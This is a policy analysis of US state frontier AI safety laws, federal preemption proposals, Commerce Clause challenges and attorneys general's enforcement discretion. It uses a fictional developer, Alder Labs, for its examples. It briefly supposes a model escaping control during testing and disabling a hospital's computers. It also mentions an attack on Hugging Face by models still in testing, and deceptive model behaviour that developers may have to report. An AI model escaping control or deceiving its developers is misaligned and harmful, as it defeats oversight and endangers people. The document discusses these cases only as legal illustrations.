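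CSIS compared nine frameworks. Six were state laws and bills, including the vetoed SB 1047. The others were the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. In all nine, developers write and publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks and take measures to reduce them. CSIS suggests that legislators in other states moved towards the final version of SB 53 once it existed, which it calls a "lock-in effect". The same companies, experts and advocacy groups also took part in many of the negotiations.

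CSIS's account of the Illinois act contains two errors, though neither affects CSIS's main finding. It gives the usual deadline for incident reports as 15 days instead of 72 hours, and it describes penalties for auditors that the act does not contain.

The widest gap CSIS found is between the American states and the European Union. The EU applies its heaviest duties from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and its code sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Even if every American state adopted the same law, a developer that sells in Europe would still face those differences.

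Michigan's bill would fit less well with the three existing laws. It would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million over a year, and it would make incident reporting voluntary. Alder could easily obey it along with the other laws, but the bill could also cover companies that the existing laws exempt.

The states' rules may not stay similar. OpenAI has asked California to widen its definition of a reportable incident. If legislators agree and the other two states keep the old definition, Alder will have to apply two tests to the same event. New York's DIGIT can also add reporting duties by rule. California's Department of Technology will recommend new definitions every year. It must consider federal and international thresholds when it does, but SB 53 does not require it to consider those of other states.

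#### Whether divergence is costly

A cost comes from the patchwork of state laws only if it would disappear once the states adopted one identical law with a single office. Duplicate filings and lawyers' fees for comparing three statutes are such costs, but the Illinois audit is not, because it would cost the same if no other state had a frontier law.

The American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* suggests that AI rules could cost the economy billions of dollars, but calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". It instead uses ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, prompted to act as compliance officers, to estimate how many hours companies would need to follow new California privacy rules and a federal reporting rule. Neither is a state frontier AI law, and the privacy rules apply to far more businesses than those laws do, so the results are a poor guide to what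 Alder would spend.

The costs fall on few companies. CSIS cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of three models above the computing threshold in May 2026, made by two companies. The true number is probably higher, since developers often do not disclose how much computing they used. These companies are also large. Duplicate work would have to cost Alder $30 million a year to reach 1% of its revenue, and it would have to cost $5 million for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. Sending similar documents to several offices seems unlikely to cost that much.

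Companies and their lawyers act as if they can comply with all three laws without much difficulty. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises developers to build a single compliance programme for all three states. It also reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on the day the Illinois House passed it. But OpenAI can absorb costs that would hurt a smaller rival, and it may have supported a moderate law to avoid a stricter one. Its endorsement is therefore better evidence that developers can comply with the laws than that compliance is cheap.

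#### Whether the cost slows useful work

The Stanford Review warns that fragmented rules could slow AI development or drive it overseas while Chinese developers catch up. The article does not identify a model that a state frontier law delayed. Moving overseas would not help a developer much, because it would still have to obey these laws to offer its models in the three states.

None of the three laws requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. Delay is more likely to come from overworked staff. If the engineers who test Alder's models for dangerous abilities also had to answer questions from three states, they might finish their tests later or do fewer of them. Alder could hire more staff, but few people have the right skills.

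The patchwork argument is therefore much stronger against state AI laws in general than against the three frontier laws. A company that uses AI to hire, lend and advertise across the country may face many rules with little in common, while a frontier developer faces three similar laws, and for now its extra work is mainly administrative. Even the American Enterprise Institute called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" in its October report on the frontier laws.

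### The same words with different meanings

Identical laws can impose different duties because officials and courts in each state interpret their own state's version. A state's highest court has the final word on what its statutes mean, so no court could impose one reading on all three states.

Suppose one of Alder's models escapes during a test in 2027 and shuts down a hospital's computers. An ambulance has to take a stroke patient to another hospital, and the 20-minute delay makes the patient's brain damage worse. In all three states, Alder must report a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". Whether the escape caused this injury could depend on the state:

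| State | How officials or judges might read "causing" | Must Alder report? |
|---|---|---|
| California | An appeal court reads SB 53 liberally, as the act requires, and holds that it is enough for the escape to have contributed to the injury | Yes |
| New York | DIGIT adopts a rule that covers only injuries the developer could have foreseen | Perhaps |
| Illinois | A judge counts only injuries that the model inflicts directly, for example by changing a patient's medicine | No |

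These readings do not conflict, because Alder can report the escape in all three states. But if developers do that to be safe, the official or court with the broadest reading in effect sets the standard for the whole country. Reporting also carries a risk for Alder, because in Illinois its report would go straight to the attorney general, who might then investigate whether Alder had broken its own framework.

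### Federal standards as substitutes

All three laws let developers follow a federal standard in place of some state duties, but none lets them substitute compliance with another state's law or with the European Union's rules. However, a developer can use one system card written for several governments as its transparency report in all three states.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how a developer can follow a federal standard in place of a state's own rules. A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's rules. A developer can then declare that it will follow that standard. It complies with the matching state duties as long as it follows the standard, and a breach of the standard is also a breach of state law.

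This can make a voluntary federal standard binding. Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance asking developers to report incidents within 48 hours, and New York designates it. Alder declares that it will follow the guidance but takes 60 hours to report an incident. The federal agency cannot penalise Alder for missing a voluntary deadline, but New York's attorney general apparently could, even though 60 hours would have met the state's own deadline.

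California and New York accept federal substitutes only for incident reporting. Illinois could accept one for its whole act, but only if the federal standard requires outside audits and deals with catastrophic risk in a similar way. The 48-hour guidance would not qualify in Illinois. Alder would then follow the federal standard in two states and Illinois's own rules in the third, so it could have more to track than before.

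Morrison Foerster notes that officials have broad discretion over which federal standards to accept. California and New York officials could disagree about whether the same standard is "substantially equivalent" to their rules, and the clauses do not require them to consult each other.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not unduly restrict that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, discusses how this limit might apply to state AI laws. The objection to such laws is that a single state, such as California, should not be able to set rules for the whole American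 market.

The Supreme Court made this objection much harder to win with in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in stalls too small for them to turn around in, wherever the farm was. Most of the farms were in other states, and the producers argued that California was in effect regulating farming across the country. They asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws with the "practical effect of controlling commerce outside the State". The Court refused and upheld the dismissal of their case. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) treats this refusal as the main way the ruling narrowed the doctrine.

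a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, by a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, accepts that the ruling narrowed the doctrine but argues that it is "far from dormant". In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, the firm adds that the clause "isn't an obstacle to all state AI regulation". Challengers still have at least three arguments.

#### Favouring local interests

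States still may not favour their own businesses over those of other states. SB 53 does not appear to do so, since it treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike. Several of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have their headquarters in California.

New York's law has a weakness here, because it exempts academic research by accredited colleges and universities "in New York State" but not by those elsewhere. If a Massachusetts university trained a frontier model and made it available in New York, it would have duties that a New York university doing the same research would not. The problem is mostly theoretical, because few universities could afford the computing power to train such a model. A court could also remove or widen the exemption without striking down the rest of the law.

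#### Regulating business outside the state

In *Ross*, the Court left open a challenge to state laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state that passed them. This could matter for SB 53 because, unlike the RAISE Act, it has no clause limiting it to models with a link to the state. Suppose a Texas company trains a frontier model in Texas, uses it only there and has no customers in California. Read literally, SB 53 would still require the company to publish a framework if its revenue were high enough.

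California could probably defend SB 53 by asking the court to read it narrowly. In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011), the state's Supreme Court presumed that California laws do not apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant them to. A judge who applied the same presumption could exempt the Texas company and leave the law in force for developers that do business in California.

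#### Burdens that outweigh the benefits

Courts can still strike down a state law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), and the Yale Journal on Regulation describes it as the main test for such laws.

The justices disagreed about the test in *Ross*. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), Reason's edited text of the decision, notes that three parts of Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion were not the opinion of the Court. Six of the nine justices still accepted that judges may weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. The pork producers lost because four justices thought they had not shown a substantial burden, and a fifth, Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges could not compare the costs to farmers with the moral benefits California claimed.

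A developer would probably have a weaker case than the pork producers, who alleged that California's rule would raise the cost of producing a pig by about 9%. California banned the sale of pork that did not comply, whereas the frontier laws do not ban any model because of its risks. The frontier laws are also meant to prevent mass deaths, a benefit that judges can weigh more easily than the moral value of treating pigs well. A challenger could reply that publishing documents does little to prevent a catastrophe, but judges usually defer to legislators about safety.

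The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI is far more bound up with interstate commerce than pork is. The argument has some merit. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and others for Texas, but Alder trains one model for everyone, so a promise it makes in its framework to satisfy New York affects its work in every state. But the pork producers had similarly argued that the country's meat supply was too interconnected to separate by state, and they lost. Alder also chooses most of its promises itself.

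*The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether companies can tell which state a user is in. Alder usually can, so it could block users in Illinois if it found the audit too expensive. But Alder would still be subject to Illinois's law if it trained or used the model at an office there.

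Critics of state regulation have begun to look beyond the courts. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) describes *Ross* as part of a retreat by judges that leaves such disputes to Congress and the executive branch. It urges both to act.

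## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress and the President have both tried to override state AI laws since 2025. By early December 2026, neither had displaced any part of SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois Act.

### How preemption works

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute prevails over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by specifying in a statute what states may no longer regulate. A federal statute can also preempt a state law that conflicts with it, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. Occasionally, federal law bars states from regulating an entire field. For example, states may not set their own radiation safety rules for nuclear power plants, even stricter ones.

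An executive order cannot override a state AI law by itself, because the President can use it to instruct federal agencies but not state officials. An agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given it the power to do so. If the President relies on lawsuits instead, the Commerce Department has to refer a state law to the Justice Department, the Justice Department has to sue, and a judge has to block the law, according to an article on the legal website Mondaq. Alder Labs must obey the law until a judge blocks it.

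### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" (quoted in Hung, 2026). It also covered AI systems and automated decision systems. California could still have passed SB 53, but its attorney general could not have enforced it until 2035.

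The moratorium did not replace the state duties with federal ones. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that this would create a "regulatory vacuum". The moratorium might also have faced a constitutional challenge. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give orders to state legislatures, and that a preemption clause must in substance regulate private parties. Defenders of the moratorium could have pointed to the federal ban on state regulation of air fares, which the Court accepts because the ban gives airlines a right to set their own prices.

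The Senate Commerce Committee turned the ban into a condition on federal funding, probably because Senate rules restrict bills of this type to budget matters. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*. The Institute for Law & AI reported that Republicans tried again in November with the annual defence bill, and that attempt also failed.

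### The executive order and its task force

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the order as a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially preempting state AI laws. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a review identifying "onerous" state AI laws. On 9 January 2026, the federal Attorney General announced a task force to sue states. The Department of Justice memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes the President's complaint about "50 different regulatory regimes".

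In April, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the only state law the order named. Axios could not establish whether the task force was behind the department's move. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department argues that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling discrimination based on race, sex and religion. Colorado has since replaced the law with a milder one, so the case may never produce a ruling on that argument.

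The task force does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ AI Litigation Task Force 2026*, an unofficial reference page, lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the task force was assessing, but an assessment has no legal effect. The argument against Colorado would not help the task force much, because the frontier laws do not deal with discrimination. The Supreme Court's ruling on California's pork law would weaken a claim that they burden interstate commerce, and there is no federal statute on frontier risk for them to conflict with. The free-speech argument that xAI is making against California's training-data law looks more promising, so the department would have a reason to wait for the Ninth Circuit's decision.

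The order also ties $21 billion in federal broadband grants to compliance with federal AI policy, according to AI Law Wiki. A state that refuses to comply loses the money, but its law stays in force. This may persuade legislators to repeal or soften a statute, but developers must still obey it in the meantime. The President needs authority from Congress to attach new conditions to money Congress has already granted, and a state could sue if it thought the President lacked that authority.

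In March 2026 the White House published recommendations asking Congress for uniform federal standards. *AI preemption*, a web briefing, lists seven subjects they cover, including child protection, free speech and the preemption of state law. According to AI Tool Briefing, the document was four pages long and had no means of enforcement. It mattered mainly because it asked Congress to preempt state law, which the executive order could not do.

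### Three proposals compared

Later proposals offered federal duties in exchange for displacing state ones. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same week in June, OpenAI asks Congress to build on the three state laws and then override them. On 16 October, Politico revealed a confidential draft bill by Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's main terms.

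| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | OpenAI's plan | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, for three years | Those that regulate "the same frontier safety risks"; no end date given | Some state AI laws; Anthropic has promised to rewrite the clause |
| Federal replacement | Frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and licensed auditors | Similar duties, plus a federal evaluation before release | Registered evaluators who periodically examine developers and their models |
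| Enforcer | US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in | Not named | Commerce Department, through the courts |
| Power to block a model | None specified in the transparency and audit duties | None | Yes, if the risk of catastrophe is imminent |
| Left to state officials | Suits under the federal act, general laws, and rules on AI after deployment | Subjects outside frontier safety, such as youth protection | Depends on the rewritten clause |
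| Consumer-protection and nuisance law | Preserved, with room for dispute | Not mentioned | Depends on the rewritten clause |

#### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan took much of their framework from SB 53, but several of their changes would affect enforcement. Their definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a model and any theft of its weights, even if nobody is hurt. That definition would almost certainly have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The draft gives developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does.

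The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. If Alder ignored its framework for 100 days, the maximum would be $100 million, whereas under the state laws the number of violations would be open to argument. A court could also order Alder to comply. Smaller frontier developers with revenue above $50 million would also face penalties, so Birch AI would lose the immunity it has under the state laws. But the ban on false statements would be narrower, covering only statements in transparency reports that the developer knew to be inaccurate.

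Each large developer would also have to hire an auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Twice a year, the auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. In Illinois, auditors will check only compliance. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, supports this part of the draft because he expects unlicensed auditors in Illinois to compete by causing their clients the least trouble. But he points out that the draft does not clearly require a developer to fix what the auditor finds inadequate.

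The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the Great American AI Act would "federalize" all three state frontier laws, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says it could preempt them. But the act's text may leave some of their duties in place. It displaces state rules on "development", meaning what a developer does before deployment, but preserves rules on what happens "upon or after" deployment. California's duty to follow a framework would probably be preempted, because a framework deals largely with testing before release. A transparency report is due on release, so California could argue that the duty to publish one survives.

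The draft is even less clear about internal use. Elsewhere in the draft, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but the preemption section has its own definition that omits this requirement. If Alder lets its own engineers use a new model, California could argue that Alder has deployed it and that state rules on internal use still apply. Naming the three statutes in the preemption clause would remove most of these doubts.

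Lawyers also disagree about which state laws the clause would cover besides the frontier laws. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), when it treated a California ban on selling certain meat as a regulation of slaughterhouses. On that approach, a child-safety rule for chatbots might be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining a model. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that he overlooks the word "model". Most state laws regulate finished products, which a company can usually adjust with filters, account settings or human review. The reply seems right about most chatbot laws, though it concedes that a few other rules would be preempted. Both sides accept that the clause would cover the three frontier laws.

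The dates create a further problem. Suppose the draft became law on 1 July 2027:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | States can no longer enforce their laws on model development |
| 28 December 2027 | Deadline for CAISI to open its incident-reporting system |
| 1 July 2028 | Deadline for large developers to publish and follow a federal framework, and to hire an auditor |
| 1 July 2030 | The federal duties and the override both end, unless Congress renews them |

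For up to a year, no government could penalise Alder for breaking its framework. California could not sue over earlier breaches either, because the draft bars states from enforcing the displaced laws at all. The state laws would presumably become enforceable again in 2030, but California's one-year limit on suing for penalties would probably have run out by then.

#### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism," in which states develop the rules and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. The plan keeps published frameworks, yearly audits, whistleblower protection and secure storage of unreleased weights. Once CAISI had enough staff, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

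In its plan, OpenAI asks for "enforceable consequences" but doesn't say who would enforce them or how large the penalties should be. The plan might leave state attorneys general a role like the one Obernolte and Trahan propose, or none. Its duty to report incidents covers "deployed models", so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face by models still in testing. OpenAI published the plan seven weeks before it disclosed that attack, and later asked California for a broader reporting duty.

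#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model's release or use, which no official can do under the three state laws. It could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the figures in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, those figures determine which risks a developer must plan for. Under Anthropic's draft, they would determine when the government may step in, and by then little time might remain to act.

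The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says Anthropic's draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. He is comparing the draft with existing federal powers, since states have no power to stop a release. He also calls it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which is apparently the successor to their June draft.

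In June, Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Anthony Cimino, head of the company's federal affairs team, said its leaked draft bill left out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*) quotes his statement and replies that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). It will remain unclear which state laws the company wants to displace until it publishes a new version.

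### Congress after the 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Republicans could still try to attach preemption to another bill before January, as they did in November 2025.

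Both parties are divided over preemption. Three Republicans and three Democrats backed the June draft when it was announced, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Democrats on a House AI commission objected that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", Bullock reports.

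The new majority will still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged strong AI legislation much more likely after the election. Trump wants federal law to override state laws, and many Democrats want stricter federal duties, so any bill that passes will probably include some of both.

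### Whether preemption would end state discretion

OpenAI promises developers "regulatory certainty" from a single national framework. A federal law could settle some questions that state officials now decide. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for developers' frameworks and define when a change to a model is substantial. But officials would still have to choose which developers to investigate and sue.

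The June draft would give more state officials that choice. Any state attorney general could opt in, receive the confidential incident reports and sue under the federal act, even in a state without its own frontier law, such as Florida. Trahan's office wants several enforcers so that the federal government is not "a single point of failure". The draft does not stop 20 states from suing Alder over the same breach.

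A suit by the US Attorney General would bar new state suits under the act over the same violations and suspend those already under way. If California sued Alder for $100 million and the federal government then sued for $1 million, California would have to wait. It could resume its case if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding decision, but a federal judgment might end California's case permanently. State attorneys general would also depend on the Commerce Department to write the rules for opting in. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety concerns.

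Federal officials can use discretion at least as freely as state officials. On 12 June 2026, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, this effectively forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, and there was no established procedure for contesting the decision.

### Whether general laws would survive

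The June draft preserves state laws "of general applicability" and remedies under the common law, the body of law that judges have developed. In an earlier commentary, Bullock warned that experts disagree about what "generally applicable" means in AI bills, but said the term should at least describe a law that does not single out AI. California's Unfair Competition Law and nuisance provisions meet that description, so the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on both, could probably continue.

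OpenAI could still argue against part of it. Under the draft, nothing "in this section" preempts general laws, but that section contains only the override. The federal duties are in other sections, and a state court order could conflict with them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim over a missing airbag, even though a federal statute expressly preserved common-law claims, because the claim would have undermined a federal rule that let carmakers choose among safety devices. If California won an order requiring OpenAI to keep models with strong hacking skills off the internet during tests, OpenAI could argue that Congress had left that choice to developers and their auditors.

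California could cite *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), a case about a nuclear worker contaminated with plutonium. The Supreme Court held that state law could allow punitive damages even though only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. A claim that OpenAI misled the public looks less likely to be preempted than the nuisance claim, because a company can obey a federal testing standard and describe its tests honestly.

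The Unfair Competition Law might give California a way around the federal government's priority. California's Supreme Court held in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) that the state law can be used to sue over breaches of a federal statute even though Congress has removed the right to sue under that statute directly. The June draft bars new state suits under the federal act while a federal case is pending. An attorney general could try to sue over the same breach under the Unfair Competition Law instead, although Alder would reply that this defeats the purpose of the bar.

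OpenAI's plan would displace state laws that "seek to regulate" frontier safety risks. A consumer-protection statute has a much wider aim, so it should survive on a natural reading. The plan also opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability, and even the 2025 moratorium had an exception for generally applicable laws. Congress would have to decide whether a nuisance order about model testing seeks to regulate frontier safety risks. Anthropic's draft currently leaves open whether it would displace either the statute or the order.

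### If the specific duties go and the broad ones stay

Suppose Congress displaced SB 53, left the Unfair Competition Law in place, and gave states no role in federal enforcement. Suppose Alder then secretly skipped a safety test that its published framework promises. Under SB 53, the attorney general could have sought a penalty for the broken promise itself. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state would have to argue that the promise misled the public or that skipping the test was unfair, and the maximum penalty for a single violation would fall from $1 million to $2,500.

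The attorney general could also challenge as unfair a practice that broke none of Alder's promises. Because the test for unfairness is unsettled, Alder would find it harder to know in advance what the law required. It would also lose SB 53's good-faith exception. The state would lose incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and would have to rely more on news stories, employees and subpoenas to find out what had gone wrong.

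Variation between states could also grow, because general consumer laws differ more than the three frontier laws do, including in their penalties. After such a change, a developer would file fewer documents but could face lawsuits in any state under laws that don't mention frontier models.

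## Arguments for and against enforcement discretion, and ways to limit it

Critics of enforcement discretion fear that companies may be unable to predict what officials will punish, that elected attorneys general may target companies because they are famous or disliked, and that officials without enough staff, evidence or will may fail to act on breaches. The first two fears are about too much enforcement and the third is about too little, so a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, if Alder Labs had two months to correct any breach before the state could sue, it would face fewer surprises, but it could ignore its framework until somebody complained.

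### Unpredictability

The objection has three premises:

1. *Officials decide how much a breach costs.* Alder's three untested releases could carry a maximum penalty of $1 million or $100 million in California, depending on how the attorney general counts violations. But a judge has the final say, and court rulings should narrow the range over time, unless every case settles.

2. *A developer therefore cannot know what officials will punish.* This is true, but a developer can usually know what the law forbids. A driver who speeds past a parked police car cannot tell whether the officer will follow, but still knows the speed limit. Alder knows that it promised outside tests and did not run them.

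3. *Companies that cannot predict penalties will promise less or report too much.* Companies have a reason to promise less whenever the state can enforce their promises, even if a statute fixes every penalty in advance. Excessive reporting is a better example, because developers really are unsure which kinds of deceptive behaviour by a model they must report.

The objection has more force against the attorney general's choice of which law to enforce. Alder could comply fully with SB 53 and still face a suit under the Unfair Competition Law, which has no settled test for an unfair practice. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) warns companies that attorneys general increasingly police AI through consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws. Making SB 53 more precise would not remove the risk of enforcement under these other laws.

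Federal intervention is less predictable than enforcement under SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier model releases "based on unspecified criteria". An attorney general who sues under SB 53 at least has to name the duty the company broke and prove the breach in court.

### Partiality

One reason to expect partiality is that an elected official gains more publicity from suing a famous company than an obscure one. In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta told a business conference that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic and described the effort as "all hands on deck" (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). But the most famous developers also train many of the most capable models, so an attorney general who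 ranked companies only by risk would probably begin with the same ones.

Another premise is that an attorney general can easily tell which large developers are political friends or enemies because there are so few of them. The small number also makes favouritism easier to notice. If the state sued Alder for skipping a test and ignored a rival that had done the same, Alder's lawyers would quickly point out the difference, much as OpenAI complained of being singled out.

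The objection also assumes that courts will rarely catch an official with a bad motive. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) supports this assumption, even though the National Rifle Association (NRA) won in the US Supreme Court. Maria Vullo once ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses DIGIT. According to the NRA, she told insurance executives in a private meeting that she would overlook their violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this would violate the First Amendment if true. But few developers would have evidence of such a conversation, and a lower court later ruled that Vullo was immune from paying damages.

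These premises show that an attorney general could act unfairly and get away with it, but not that any has done so with a frontier developer. Party loyalty does not seem to explain the attention to AI companies, since a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general asked Congress in September to regulate the industry immediately (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026). Bipartisan agreement is weaker evidence that attorneys general are not pursuing popular targets, because a case against a large AI company may please voters in both parties.

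### Neglect

1. *Officials will not discover most breaches.* ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law contains "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly observes that outsiders have made few assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks. Some breaches are obvious, such as a missing framework, but outsiders are unlikely to notice a skipped internal test.

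2. *They lack the staff to pursue the breaches they do discover.* One critic of New York's first RAISE text, Kevin Frazier, predicted that the attorney general would have limited resources and would allocate them badly, as Bullock recounts. Shen and colleagues find little AI expertise in California's government. The small number of developers helps here, because a few lawyers could read every framework in a week. Proving what happened inside a company would take much longer.

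3. *Nobody can force them to act.* This is largely true within a single state. But a developer that operates nationally answers to three attorneys general from 2027, and all three would have to ignore a breach for it to go unpunished.

If the premises hold, breaking a promise can be cheaper than keeping it. Suppose an outside test costs Alder $400,000, and skipping it counts as one violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million. If Alder considered only the money, it would run the test only if it put the chance of paying the maximum penalty above 40%. If the state has a 10% chance of discovering the breach, and then a 50% chance of suing and winning the maximum, Alder's chance of paying is 5% and its expected penalty is $50,000. Bad publicity would add to the cost only if the breach became public.

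Officials may not use even the information they receive. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use could become a formality unless Cal OES analyses and shares them. Developers must file the summaries even when nothing has changed.

### The case for discretion

The most common argument for discretion is that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. John Bailey's October 2026 study for the American Enterprise Institute favours mandatory transparency as a first step because the technology "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study from November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in bad policies, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. They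 see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws while companies design their own precautions.

Fixed rules can also stop measuring what legislators care about. The Institute for Law & AI calls this the "governance misspecification problem" and discusses computing thresholds as an example. Distilled models can fall below the threshold despite their abilities.

This argument supports flexible duties better than it supports flexible enforcement. A legislature could let developers write their own frameworks and still require the attorney general to investigate every breach. The case for letting officials choose which breaches to pursue depends on two more arguments, about proportionality and scarce resources.

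Proportion matters because developers can break the same duty in very different ways. A letter would be enough if Alder warned the police about an escaped model at once but filed the form an hour late, but the state should probably sue if Alder hid the escape for a month. An automatic penalty for every late report would also encourage developers to report every odd result, and Cal OES might then miss the serious ones. Shen and colleagues describe a similar response to a rule on sesame, an allergen. More food products began to list sesame as an ingredient because companies ran less risk by reporting too much.

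Even well-funded offices have limited resources. Shen and colleagues warn that policing disclosure can take staff away from work on more harmful practices. For example, if New York's ASSET unit had to pursue every incomplete disclosure statement, it would have less time for its work on chatbots.

An attorney general can decide each case individually and still publish the factors that guide the decision, so none of these arguments requires officials to keep their reasons secret.

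### How officials have used similar powers

State laws on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, offer a useful comparison. Illinois in 2008 and Texas in 2009 both required companies to get people's consent before collecting such data. Illinois let the affected people sue, while Texas left enforcement to its attorney general.

Texas brought no case under that law for 13 years, until Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta in 2022. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion. This history supports all three objections to some extent, because the state left the law unused for years, then applied it to one of the world's best-known companies for an amount that few people would have predicted. It also shows that a law can still harm companies after a long period without lawsuits.

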